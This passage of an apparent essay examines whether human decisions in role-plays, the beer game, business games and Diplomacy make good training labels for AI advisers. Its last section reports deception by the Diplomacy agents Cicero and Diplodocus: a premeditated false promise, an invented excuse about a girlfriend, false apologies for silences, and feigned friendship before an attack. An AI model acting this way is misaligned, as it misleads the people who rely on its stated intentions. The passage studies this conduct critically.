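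Giving each party its own model would restore the exchange, but may not help if the models misjudge one another's reactions. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) had models predict events step by step and found that their errors accumulated, especially when they had to imagine what other people would do. On the betting site Polymarket, specially trained models forecast prices 24 hours ahead more accurately in a single step than by working through the steps in between, even when given a record of the trading during that time. A market with many traders is very different from four people at a table, so this result doesn't refute Green's method, but developers can't assume that acting out a conflict helps models as it helped students.

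### A correct forecast of a bad decision

The supermarket chain accepted Philco's plan, as the role-players had predicted. Armstrong, who took the case from a book about marketing failures, adds that the relationship was ill-fated. The players' answer was correct as a forecast but would have been poor advice. A model trained to give the players' choices as advice would recommend that the next supermarket accept a similar plan.

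The Panalba case shows the same problem more starkly. Armstrong made up some details to make the case extreme. In his version, an unbiased group of scientists had unanimously recommended that Upjohn stop selling the drug. None of the 83 role-played boards withdrew it, and about three-quarters chose to keep selling it and fight the ban, as Upjohn really did. When Armstrong asked 71 people without a role what they would do, only 2 per cent wanted to keep marketing the drug. The role-play was realistic because it reproduced the pressures that led real directors to a harmful decision.

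Forecasts can still improve decisions. If *p* is the probability that the supermarket accepts, the value to Philco of making the offer is:

value of offering = *p* × (value if accepted) + (1 − *p*) × (value if refused)

Role-play helps to estimate *p*, but the two values must come from other sources, such as sales figures from similar schemes. If the deal would lose money, an accurate forecast that the chain will accept the deal is a reason not to offer it.

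Armstrong mentions a role-play in which American officers tested the strategy of bombing North Vietnam and concluded that limited bombing would fail. The government chose limited bombing anyway, and it failed. This is a single famous example, though, and Green's accuracy figures don't measure how often such conclusions are right, because he scored only the decisions, not their consequences.

### Which labels the results support

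The best-supported label from role-play is the other side's reaction, such as whether a union will strike, a board will sell or a government will release water. Armstrong suggests using the share of sessions with each outcome as its probability, so a strike in four sessions out of five means 80 per cent. Under the logarithmic reward that Turtel and colleagues used, the role-play shares in Green's eight conflicts would score −0.54 on average. Equal probabilities for every option would score −1.29, and the shares of students choosing each answer without role-play would do worse, at about −1.42.

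These labels are useful mainly for unresolved disputes, since a developer who knows how a conflict ended can use the real decision instead. They are best supported for negotiations between a few parties. Only one of the eight conflicts was between countries, and it ended without a war, so the results are weak evidence about when governments go to war.

An adviser also needs to know how the other side would react to offers that nobody made. Role-players could try ten offers, but the real response is known for only one of them. Labeling the others with role-played responses assumes that the method works equally well for offers that the real parties never made. Green did not measure whether a decision was wise or left a company better off three years later, so his results cannot support labels for either.

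The expert time required also limits the number of labels. Green estimated that preparing one conflict and running ten role-plays takes the equivalent of about 50 hours of an expert's time. At that rate, producing the 5,120 questions that Turtel and colleagues used for training would take 256,000 hours. A developer could more realistically role-play a few dozen current disputes, record an AI adviser's predictions of how each side will react, and score both the adviser and the role-players when the disputes end.

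## Management games: the beer game, and players followed into their careers

Green's role-players often predicted what real people decided, but nobody measured whether the decisions were good. In the beer distribution game, researchers can score each decision by its cost in dollars and compare players' orders with decades of data on how real firms order goods. MIT developed the game in the 1960s to teach management students about delays, and its players have ranged from high school students to chief executives.

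### How the beer game works

Four players each run one firm in a supply chain. The retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Each week, every player ships what their customers have ordered and decides how much to order from their supplier or, at the factory, how much to brew. Beer arrives at least three weeks after a player orders it, and later if the supplier has run out.

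A case in stock costs its owner $0.50 a week, and a case that a firm owes but can't yet deliver costs $1.00 a week. The team tries to minimize the total cost for all four firms. Players may not talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

Sterman turned the game into an experiment in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (1987), the working paper behind a well-known 1989 article. Each firm began with 12 cases in stock. Customers bought four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 onwards, and nothing else changed. Every player put $1 into a pot for the team with the lowest costs. Sterman told them the game would last 50 weeks but stopped it after about 36, so that nobody could prepare for the end. This is a simple remedy for the endgame effect that complicated SIGNAL's results.

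Over four years, 192 people played 48 of these games. Sterman discarded the games with serious bookkeeping errors, which left 11 games and 44 players, a mix of MIT students and business executives. Players in the discarded games tended to run up slightly higher costs, so the remaining players were probably a little better than average.

Their teams spent $2,028 on average. Sterman's benchmark was $204, the lowest cost he could reach with a simple ordering rule that used only the information players had. Customers never bought more than eight cases a week, yet the factories' weekly orders peaked at 32 cases on average. Firms ran out of beer and fell behind on deliveries, then ended up with far too much stock. Orders swung more widely the further they were from the customer, a pattern economists call the bullwhip effect.

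### Forgetting what is already on the way

Sterman described the players' behaviour with a rule, which looks like this with simplified symbols:

O = max(0, D + α(T − S − βL))

- O is the player's order this week, which cannot be negative.
- D is the demand the player expects from the firm below.
- S is the beer in stock, minus any the firm owes.
- L is the supply line, meaning beer that the player has ordered but not received.
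- T is the target for stock plus the part of the supply line that the player counts.
- α is the share of the gap between target and actual that the player tries to close each week.
- β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account.

The player also updates expected demand, D, each week. The new D is θ times the latest incoming order plus (1 − θ) times the old D, so θ measures how quickly the player's expectations respond to new orders.

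The most important number is β, the fraction of beer ordered but not yet delivered that a player takes into account. A player with a β of 0 forgets an order until it arrives. Sterman compares such a player to a restaurant customer who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, because the first one hasn't come and she is still hungry.

The rule accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in a typical player's orders. Players counted an average of 34 per cent of their supply line (β = 0.34), and only five of the 44 counted more than two-thirds. The average α was 0.26. In Sterman's simulations, costs were lowest when α and β were both 1.

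An example with a single firm shows how the mistake causes swings. Suppose the firm has been selling and ordering four cases a week, its supplier always delivers after three weeks, and it wants 12 cases in stock. In week 1, demand rises to eight cases a week and stays there. The player expects this demand to continue and closes half the gap each week (α = 0.5).

In week 1, four cases arrive and eight leave, so stock falls from 12 to 8. A player who ignores the supply line orders 8 + 0.5 × (12 − 8) = 10 cases. The next two deliveries are still only four cases each, because the player ordered them before demand rose. Stock falls to 4 and then to 0, and the player orders 12 and then 14 cases. A player who counts the supply line aims for a total of 20 cases, with 12 in stock and the usual eight on the way. She also orders 10 cases in week 1, but she takes them into account when she places her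 next orders.

| Week | Stock, supply line ignored | Order | Stock, supply line counted | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 13 | 2 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 | 3 | 8.1 |
| 6 | 12 | 8 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 17 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 8 |
| 8 | 20 | 4 | 3.9 | 8 |
| 9 | 20 | 4 | 3.9 | 8 |

The forgetful player's orders then climb again, to 11 cases in week 14, although customers have bought 8 a week throughout. The supplier sees orders rise to 14 cases, fall to 4 and rise again. If the player running the supplier makes the same mistake, the swings grow at the next firm too.

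With a more aggressive player, whose α is 0.65, the swings in this example would grow over time instead of fading. The factory player in a team called Grizzly had that α and a β of 0. That player's orders reached 50 cases a week, and the factory later held 69 cases for which there was little demand.

The order of 14 cases in week 3 looks sensible because the shelves are empty and customers are buying twice as much as before. The excess appears only from week 7. A person asked in week 3 to rate the order would probably approve of it, so immediate ratings would reward the decisions that cause the excess.

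### What imitation would copy

After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. Few blamed their own decisions, and many said they needed better forecasts of demand. But a player who ignores the supply line would order too much even with a perfect forecast.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to train a judge model on players' reasons, because the model would learn to blame the customers. The players gave these explanations before they learned what customers had bought, so they sincerely misunderstood what had happened and were not adjusting their story to fit the answer.

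Sterman also ran a test that closely resembles imitation learning. He replaced each player with the rule fitted to that player's orders and simulated the games again, and costs fell by only about 5 per cent. The rule removed the players' random week-to-week changes but kept their habit of forgetting the supply line. Better values for α, β and the other numbers in the same rule would have cut costs by 90 per cent.

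Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told every player how likely each level of customer demand was, and the swings in orders still appeared. Practice seems to help more. In two experiments by Fu and Gonzalez at Carnegie Mellon University, people who played repeatedly improved significantly. A developer who uses game records therefore needs to know how many games each player had already played.

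### Whether real firms do the same

Case studies have found the bullwhip effect in the supply chains for pasta, soup and toys. But Bray and Mendelson (2012) point out in *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* that researchers rarely write case studies about firms without it. Broader studies give mixed results. In *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect*, Cachon, Randall and Schmidt found it in only 39 of 75 US industries. The number rose to 61 when they removed seasonal changes, which firms can predict and prepare for.

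Industry totals can hide what individual firms do, so Bray and Mendelson examined data from 1974 to 2008 on 4,689 public US companies. At about 65 per cent of them, orders varied more than sales. The extra variability averaged 15.8 per cent of the variability of demand, and was 6.7 per cent for the median company. The average was a third lower from 1995 to 2008 than in the two decades before.

Sterman's players were much more erratic. The variance of their orders rose by 60 to 96 per cent at each step from retailer to factory. The comparison is rough because company accounts cover three months at a time and hide weekly swings. In the car industry, the effect can be as large as in the game. *Production Smoothing and the Bullwhip Effect* found it in 99 per cent of 162 car models, and production was on average 2.2 times as variable as sales. Even so, production of three-quarters of the models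 was steadier than it would have been if changing production cost nothing.

Real firms may also have different reasons for their swings. Bray and Mendelson show mathematically that varying orders more than sales can be the cheapest policy if running out of stock or holding too much costs more than changing production. They attribute 30 per cent of the effect to changes in demand that firms knew about more than nine months ahead, which seems unlike panic. Sterman himself doubts that managers forget what they have ordered. He suggests that the real problem is that competitors don't know one another's plans, as when developers all start office buildings at the same time.

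The beer game therefore resembles real business only in part. Most firms amplify swings in demand, but usually less than the players did and perhaps for other reasons. The evidence that players decide badly is much stronger, since they spent ten times as much as they would have by following a simple rule. Training a model on real firms' orders instead of players' would probably make its orders less extreme, but the data still would not show which swings were mistakes and which were good business.

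### Language models as beer-game players

Language models can now beat students at the beer game. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) put a language model in each of the four roles and compared the costs in the game with those of more than 100 Georgia Tech students. GPT-5 mini had costs 33 per cent lower than the students'. Qwen-3 4B, a small model, had costs 77 per cent lower, and up to 80 per cent lower when the researchers limited its budget and told every firm what customers were buying. The older GPT-4o mini had costs about twice as high as the students'.

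Some games went much worse than these averages suggest. In 30 runs of the same game, GPT-5 mini's average cost was 3,927, but its worst was 8,644. When the researchers asked Qwen for each order 10 or even 100 times and used the most common answer, its orders still varied about as much. They conclude that the model lacked a sound ordering policy and that repeating the question cannot supply one.

Training on the game's own costs worked much better. Long and colleagues judged each order by everything the firm paid from that week until the end of the game:

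reward for the order in week *t* = −(c_t + c_(t+1) + … + c_T)

Here *c* is the firm's cost in a week, and *T* is the last week. Training compared this reward with those for the same firm and week in other runs, and made orders with higher rewards more likely. In the example above, the excess stock that followed the order of 14 cases would lower that order's reward. This does not fully solve the credit assignment problem, because the same costs also depend on later orders and on the other three firms, but comparing many runs averages out some of these other effects.

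The researchers trained the model with random customer demand, then tested it on the standard game, in which demand rises from four cases to eight. Qwen's average cost fell from 1,585 to 952, and its worst from 2,847 to 1,353. The successful version was a single model that learned from all four positions. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's costs alone, extreme orders persisted.

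This is good evidence that a game's results can teach a model to handle delays within that game. It is weaker evidence about real supply chains, where unfamiliar events occur. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested four newer models, with no special training for the game, on one such event. The game's supply chain included an importer whose goods came through a port. A first warning gave a 50 per cent chance that a typhoon would close the port, and an update raised this to 70 per cent or lowered it to 30.

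In normal weather, the four models' costs were 4 to 77 per cent higher than those of a standard restocking formula. All four did better than a rule based on Sterman's average player, which cost more than twice as much as the formula. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Sol counted between 47 and 90 per cent of their supply line, whereas Sterman's players counted 34 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 counted at most 27 per cent, and in two of the four positions it ordered more when more goods were already on the way.

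The best response to the warning was a little extra stock at the importer, which saved about 1 per cent. Sonnet, Opus and Sol ordered roughly two to four times the extra stock needed to cover the expected shortage. Even their retailers and wholesalers stocked up, although the port did not supply them directly. One Sonnet retailer explained that a possible closure "argues for ordering slightly above the mean demand". Sonnet's wholesaler emptied the importer's stock and left the importer unable to meet later orders, though the retailer's reasoning sounds prudent for one firm.

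On average, the warning raised costs in every model's chain, but with just ten demand patterns in the experiment, the increase was clear only for Opus and Sonnet. All four models ran with little reasoning effort, so they might do better with more. The results still show that a model can handle ordinary delays better than people and misjudge an uncertain warning in the same chain. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) proposes using language models as controllable stand-ins for human players, but models that count twice as much of the supply line as people do would be poor substitutes.

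### Following students into their careers

The beer game covers one kind of decision, but many business schools also use broader games in which students run a whole company and compete with their classmates. If skill in these games reflects good judgment, the best players should do better at work.

In the first study to test for such a link, Norris and Snyder surveyed 100 former students five years after graduation, and 54 per cent replied. The students' results in the game were unrelated to their promotions, their pay rises or how close to chief executive they had risen. But the game was simple, and students had played in teams, so a weak player could share a strong team's score.

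Wolfe and Roberts (1983), in *A Longitudinal Study of the External Validity of a Business Management Game*, had 142 final-year students each run a company alone in a more complex game, competing in groups of eight over ten rounds of decisions. Wolfe and Roberts ranked the students on profits and on two measures of return, which together determined 55 per cent of the course grade. Five years later, 82 of the students reported their pay, promotions and job satisfaction.

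The correlation between game results and salary was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It appears in the paper as −0.27 only because first place counted as 1 and last place as 8. With 82 replies, the true figure could plausibly lie between 0.05 and 0.46, so the finding is less secure than the paper's significance levels suggest.

Some of this link reflects general academic ability. Students with high grades in their main subject also tended to do well in the game, and those grades predicted salary about as well as the game did. Among students with equal grades, the correlation between game results and salary would be only about 0.18. Wolfe and Roberts still found that game earnings improved the prediction of salary after accounting for grades and English test scores.

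In a second study, *Peer Group Indicators of the External Validity of Business Games* (Wolfe and Roberts, 1992), students played the same game in teams of four or five. Afterwards they ranked their teammates on qualities such as leadership, influence on decisions and likely career success. The table compares the average of these rankings with the company results from the first study.

| | Solo players (1983) | Team players (1992) |
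|---|---|---|
| Students followed for five years | 82 of 142 | 142 of 159 |
| Measure of play | Company's financial results | Teammates' rankings |
| Correlation with pay | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Correlation with promotions | 0.16, not significant | 0.32 |
| Correlation with job satisfaction | 0.19 | No significant link |

Teammates' opinions predicted promotions better than financial results did, although chance alone would produce a gap this large almost one time in four. If the gap is real, one likely reason is that bosses tend to promote people who impress their colleagues, as these players had impressed their teammates. Teammates' opinions would then be useful to a recruiter but weak evidence of whether a player's decisions were good. Wolfe and Roberts did not report whether the teams that made the most money had the most successful members.

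The careers data have other weaknesses. The salaries that team players recalled from a year earlier correlated only 0.66 with what they had originally reported. Accountants started on higher pay than marketing graduates, whatever their skill. Forty-one of the team players took further degrees, which interrupted their earnings. Few had reached even middle management after five years, so most had not yet faced the company-wide decisions that the game was supposed to represent.

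### Strategy games and assessment centres

Commercial strategy games may also reveal some managerial skills. *Good gamers, good managers?* (Simons, Wohlgenannt and colleagues, 2020) compared business students' scores in *Civilization*, in which players build an empire over thousands of years, with assessments of their managerial skills. High scorers were better at solving problems and at organising and planning. An earlier paper on the project, *Do Good Gamers Make Good Students?*, found a link between game scores and grades among 40 students but had no data on their performance at work. With 40 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be statistically significant, so a study this small would miss many modest relationships and tends to exaggerate the ones it finds.

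Many employers already use simulations to choose managers. At an assessment centre, candidates work through exercises that imitate parts of a manager's job while trained observers rate them. *Assessment centers vs situational judgment tests* (2016) compared such ratings with a video test of judgment and a test of general mental ability, using pay rises at a large utility company to measure success. The company's records are better evidence than former students' memories. But if a company promotes people because of their ratings, the ratings will look accurate whether or not those people were good managers.

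Researchers often correct correlations of this kind upwards. One correction allows for errors in measuring success:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same answer. If we treat the 0.66 from the salary reports as their reliability, correcting for it raises the team players' correlation from 0.22 to 0.22 / √0.66 = 0.27. Another correction accounts for employers seeing the later performance only of people they hired, who are more alike than the original candidates. Both corrections can be reasonable, but they depend on assumptions about data that nobody has, and neither makes pay a measure of good decisions.

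### What a modest correlation permits

A correlation of 0.27 justifies giving a good player's advice slightly more weight. If we pick two of the solo players at random, the one who did better in the game would also earn more about 59 per cent of the time, assuming both measures follow a bell curve. We would expect a player who beat 84 per cent of the class to reach only about the 60th percentile for pay. If this player and an average one disagree about opening a new factory, the better player's record should tip a close decision, but not outweigh a good argument from the average player.

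Combining many players' advice helps when their mistakes differ and cancel out. In the beer game, the mistakes mostly don't cancel out, because nearly everyone undercounts the supply line. A weighted vote among Sterman's players would still have ordered too much, just as repeated votes failed to steady Qwen.

The correlation describes differences between people over a whole game, while a training label has to apply to a single decision. A student who finished first after ten rounds may have made seven good decisions and three bad ones that were hidden by good luck or weak rivals, so the correlation does not show that any particular move was right.

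Results can help identify good individual decisions, at least within one game. In *Are Good Strategy Decisions Consistently Good?*, Wellington, Faria and Hutchinson divided 423 marketing students into 73 competing groups. In each round, they took the most profitable decision in the class and gave it to extra companies in the other groups. After eight rounds, these companies had an average rank of 1.47, compared with 4.36 for the students. The success of the best decisions was therefore not entirely due to weak opponents or luck, and these decisions would make reasonable labels for the same game.

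It is much less certain that the skill carries over to another game. Wellington and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students played the same marketing game twice, and their two results had a correlation of 0.45. When another group played two different marketing games, the correlation was 0.06. The reported significance level implies that this second group had only about 27 people, so the study could have missed a fairly strong link. But if success hardly carries over from one marketing game to another, a developer has little reason to assume that it carries over to a real company.

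A developer could test fairly quickly whether training on the beer game improves real ordering decisions. A model trained on beer-game costs could recommend orders for some of a retailer's warehouses while the retailer used its usual method for the others. Because deliveries take weeks, a year of stock and shortage records would show which method was cheaper.

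## Diplomacy: training AI on the moves of human players

Sterman's simulations showed that a copy of a beer-game player repeats the player's mistakes, but he had only 44 players to copy. People who play the board game Diplomacy online have left records of more than 100,000 games. AI researchers have used these records to study how well a system can play by imitating people, and what it needs besides imitation.

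In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power in the years before the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres, and a player who holds 18 centres wins. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Everyone then writes orders for their armies and fleets, which all take effect at once. A unit can move, stay put, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. Players rarely get far without allies, but only one can win outright, and no promise is binding.

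In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, an AI agent that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* how they trained it on 125,261 games from the website webDiplomacy. Players had exchanged 12.9 million messages in 40,408 of these games. Cicero then played 40 fast games in an online league, with five minutes for each round of talks. It scored 25.8 per cent on average, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4 per cent. Seven equally good players would each average 14.3 per cent. Cicero ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than one game.

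### How Cicero used the archive

To teach Cicero to talk, Meta's team trained a language model on the messages to predict what a player wrote next, given the board and the conversation so far. A model trained only this way would sound like a player, but its messages would have little connection with its own moves. The team therefore labelled every message in the archive with an "intent", the moves that the message implied for its sender and recipient.

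The team trained a second model to predict moves from conversations and used its predictions as labels. The moves players later made would have been less reliable, because a player might have lied or changed her mind. The second model was trained only on turns in which an automatic lie detector classified the player as truthful. On a small test set, 97 per cent of its labels matched the content of the message, against 77 per cent for a simpler method.

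During a game, a planning program chose Cicero's moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit them. Filters removed nonsense, messages that contradicted the plan and messages that would make the plan less effective, such as a warning to the victim of an attack. Experts reviewed unfiltered sample messages for 126 situations and judged 93 per cent consistent with the plan, compared with 76 per cent of those from a language model that was given neither the plan nor the state of the board.

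The recorded moves served instead as training data for another model, which predicted what a person would do in a given position after a given conversation. The planner started from these predictions.

### Why neither imitation nor self-play was enough

Imitation learning trains a model to repeat players' recorded moves. Used alone, it produces a model that predicts people's moves well but tends to play worse than they do. In chess, *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model trained on strong amateurs' moves is clearly weaker than those amateurs, except in very fast games. Strong players look ahead before they move, and the model learns their moves without learning to look ahead. Models trained on weak players' moves, however, seem to beat those players, because each person's odd mistakes average out.

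In self-play, a system trains on games against copies of itself and needs no human records. This works very well in chess and Go, where two players have exactly opposite interests. With enough computing power, self-play in such a game approaches a policy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee doesn't extend to games with alliances, because players can cooperate in many ways and people use only some of them. Jacob and colleagues compare the problem to that of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local custom about who goes first even if another custom would work as well.

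*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) tested this with DORA, an agent that learned from self-play alone. It played a version of Diplomacy in which players can communicate only through their moves. DORA was better than any human in the two-player game. In the seven-player game, a single DORA among six agents trained on human records did no better than average, and one of those agents among six DORAs lost badly. Each kind of agent did well among its own kind, so DORA had probably learned workable customs that people do not share.

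Starting from human play and then switching to self-play doesn't solve the problem. In *No Press Diplomacy* (2019), Paquette, Lu and colleagues trained an agent on more than 150,000 human games and then improved it through self-play. The improved agent beat older programs, but Jacob and colleagues report that the self-play led to a breakdown in cooperation. Nothing in the training rewarded the agent for keeping the human customs it had started with.

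### Anchoring a planner to human play

Jacob and colleagues' solution was to charge the planner for departing from human play. The planner chooses a policy π that maximises

expected gain − λ × (distance between π and τ)

Here τ(a) is the rate at which people choose action *a* in that position, which the imitation model estimates. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The number λ sets the strength of the anchor. If *u*(a) is the expected gain from an action, the best policy under this rule is

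π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(*u*(a)/λ)

where ∝ means that the right-hand sides are scaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that people in a certain position betray their ally 10 per cent of the time and keep faith the other 90 per cent, and that betrayal gains 1 unit more. At λ = 1, the weight on betrayal is 0.1 × e¹ = 0.27 and the weight on keeping faith is 0.9, so the agent betrays 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.9) = 23 per cent of the time. At λ = 0.2, the weight on betrayal is 0.1 × e⁵ = 14.8, so the agent betrays 94 per cent of the time.

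| Strength of the anchor | Agent betrays if people do so 10% of the time | Agent betrays if people do so 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No limit (pure imitation) | 10% | 0.1% |
| λ = 1 | 23% | 0.3% |
| λ = 0.5 | 45% | 0.7% |
| λ = 0.2 | 94% | 13% |

The formula multiplies the odds of betrayal by e^(gain/λ), so a weak anchor can make betrayal common even if human players rarely do it. The anchor rules out only moves that people never make. A developer who wants an adviser never to recommend a move that a few players made has to add a separate rule.

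The gain also depends on what the other players do, and they are planning too. The algorithm therefore starts with a guess about every player's policy, works out how each would respond to the others, and repeats this many times, averaging the results.

With λ at 0.1, Jacob and colleagues' agent predicted human orders about as accurately as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as high against six imitation agents. With λ at 0.001, a much weaker anchor to human play, the agent scored higher and predicted people better than a planner with no anchor. Staying somewhat close to human play made the agent a stronger player, at least against opponents that resembled people.

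A tournament with human players gave similar results. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, used the anchor during self-play as well as during games, and called the resulting agent Diplodocus. Four agents (two versions of Diplodocus, DORA and one other) each played 50 games without messages, always against six people. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two Diplodocus versions ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. The margins of error were wide enough that the best people may have been as good as Diplodocus. Three expert players studied the games without knowing which agent was which, and all named a Diplodocus version as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

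The tournament also guarded against the endgame effect by ending games at random. Players knew that from the game year 1909 onwards, a game had a 20 per cent chance of ending at the start of each year, rising to 40 per cent in 1913. They therefore couldn't plan to betray an ally on a known last turn, when the ally could no longer retaliate. However, a contractor mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

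Cicero used the anchor mainly to predict other people. For its own moves, it picked the single action with the highest *u*(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ set to only 0.003. In the example above, it would always betray if the gain exceeded 0.003 × log(0.9/0.1), or about 0.007 units. Human habits therefore barely restrained Cicero's own moves when its planner calculated even a small advantage.

The estimate of that advantage also left out some long-term effects. The model behind *u* had learned from games without conversation, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages would affect relationships later in the game. Cicero could therefore undervalue a reputation for keeping promises, the kind of delayed consequence that long-horizon judgment has to take into account.

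Maximising an average score can also reward strategies that sometimes lose badly. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes recollections from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. He recalls that Diplodocus, playing Germany, often built fleets and left its border with France weak, which worked because most French players did not attack. Zijlstra suspects that the full strategy would raise his own average score, but he still avoids it because he hates the idea of throwing away a game that he would otherwise do well in. A government has even more reason to be careful, since it cannot make up for a lost war by winning later ones.

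### What a betrayal reveals about a player's values

A developer may also want to infer the players' values, so that an AI system can pursue them with better planning. This approach, called inverse reinforcement learning, often assumes that people choose according to

P(a) ∝ exp(β*Q*(a))

where *Q*(a) is how much the player values the expected result of an action, and β is how reliably she picks the action she values more. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a high β she almost always picks the best action. This is the anchoring formula with β in place of 1/λ and every action equally common at the start. The developer then looks for the values that make the recorded moves most likely.

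Suppose a player running Austria promises Russia peace and then attacks. If *D* is the value she puts on attacking minus the value she puts on keeping her promise, the probability that she attacks is 1 / (1 + e^(−β*D*)). The table gives three explanations of her move, all with β = 1.

| Explanation | Gain she expects on the board | Value she puts on the deceit itself | *D* | Probability of attack |
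|---|---|---|---|---|
| She loves winning | 2 | −1 | 1 | 73% |
| She approves of deceit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| She has misread the map, and the attack will really cost her 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 73% |

All three explain the attack equally well, but they would lead to very different advisers. An adviser with the first player's values would betray an ally only for a large gain. One with the second player's values would betray allies even for no gain. One with the third player's values, but who read the map correctly, would have kept the promise.

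More games would help somewhat. If the player also betrays allies when an attack gains nothing, love of winning becomes a less likely explanation for the betrayals. But the formula treats mistakes as random, so a mistake that a player keeps making looks like a preference. Applying it to the beer game might suggest that Sterman's players wanted large stocks of unsold beer.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that no amount of observation removes this ambiguity in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They split a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the actions, and for any set of actions and any reward function, some planner would produce those actions from that reward function. For example, someone who tries to win and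 plans well makes the same moves as someone who tries to lose and always picks the worst way to lose.

Scientists usually resolve this sort of ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found that preferring simpler explanations does not help. One of the simplest explanations is that the person wants nothing and her planner produces the moves she made. Another is that she values each move for its own sake. Both are simpler than any realistic account of human wants and biases. Flipping two signs in the realistic account also gives an opposite account, which has the same moves but reversed values and takes only a little more code to describe. The argument depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, because any explanation can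 be short in a contrived one.

Because of this result, a developer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they err. A developer can fairly safely assume that most Diplomacy players want to win, though the pranksters in SIGNAL show that some players of any online game do not. A similar assumption about governments would be much harder to defend because they have no agreed score.

Asking players about their intentions can narrow the possible explanations for a broken promise. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024), people entered their planned moves before each round of talks and marked the messages they sent as true, false or neutral. If a player marked her promise to Russia as false, she did not break it simply because she changed her mind. Relying on these labels also assumes that players marked their messages honestly, but they had little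 to gain by mislabeling them.

### Deceit that the rules allow

Diplomacy players know that the game allows lying, but whether Cicero lied is disputed because Meta had presented it as honest. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled its dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful". Mike Lewis, one of the researchers, went further in a statement quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*, saying that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab". According to Lewis, its messages matched its plans at the time, but those plans sometimes changed.

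Meta's team had a practical reason for this design. Andrew Goff, a leading player who worked on the project, told Vice that Cicero performed better when it did not lie, and that training had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data" (*Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*). He said that even warning a victim of an attack did not hurt Cicero's results.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, searched the published game transcripts and found conduct that Meta's paper had not mentioned. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany that Germany would move into the North Sea. It then promised to help England defend that sea, and told Germany that England believed the promise. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception rather than a change of mind, because Cicero had made the plan with Germany before it reassured England. In another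 game, after a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

A defender could reply that each of Cicero's messages might have been true when sent, because Cicero recalculated its plan after every one. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later critique, admits that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. If someone's intentions change every few seconds, their statements of intent are worthless to anyone who relies on them. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also judges Cicero by what it led others to believe, and classes it as deceptive even though its developers aimed for honesty. The transcripts alone can't show what Cicero planned at each moment. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged its planned moves in their own games, and a similar log for the North Sea game could show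 whether the promise was false when Cicero made it.

Some of Cicero's other conduct does not depend on this question. Its honesty mechanism compared messages with planned moves, so it could not check a claim about a girlfriend or catch silence. Zijlstra told Dharna and colleagues that when Cicero planned to attack someone, the filters often rejected every honest message as harmful to the plan, and Cicero sent nothing. On the next turn it would often apologise for not seeing the other player's message in time. He presumes that it learned this excuse from human players, who often use it after a silence. Many opponents accepted the excuse and kept cooperating.

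Diplodocus did something similar without sending messages. In one game it entered Zijlstra's territory, then gave his units support they did not need, which he took as an offer of friendship. When he left himself a little exposed, it attacked him at once.

Cicero still broke fewer promises than people did. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero and knew that an AI was taking part. A program that compared promises with later moves flagged broken commitments in 0.8 per cent of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5 per cent of people's messages to one another. Only about half of the flagged cases were correct, and the program looked only for broken promises about moves. People nonetheless suspected 14 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7 per cent of other people's. They also lied to Cicero more often, in about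 5 per cent of their messages to it and 2 per cent of their messages to people.

Cicero's statements about its moves can therefore fairly be called "largely honest" by the standard of human players, but its design could not guarantee the claim that it would "never intentionally backstab."

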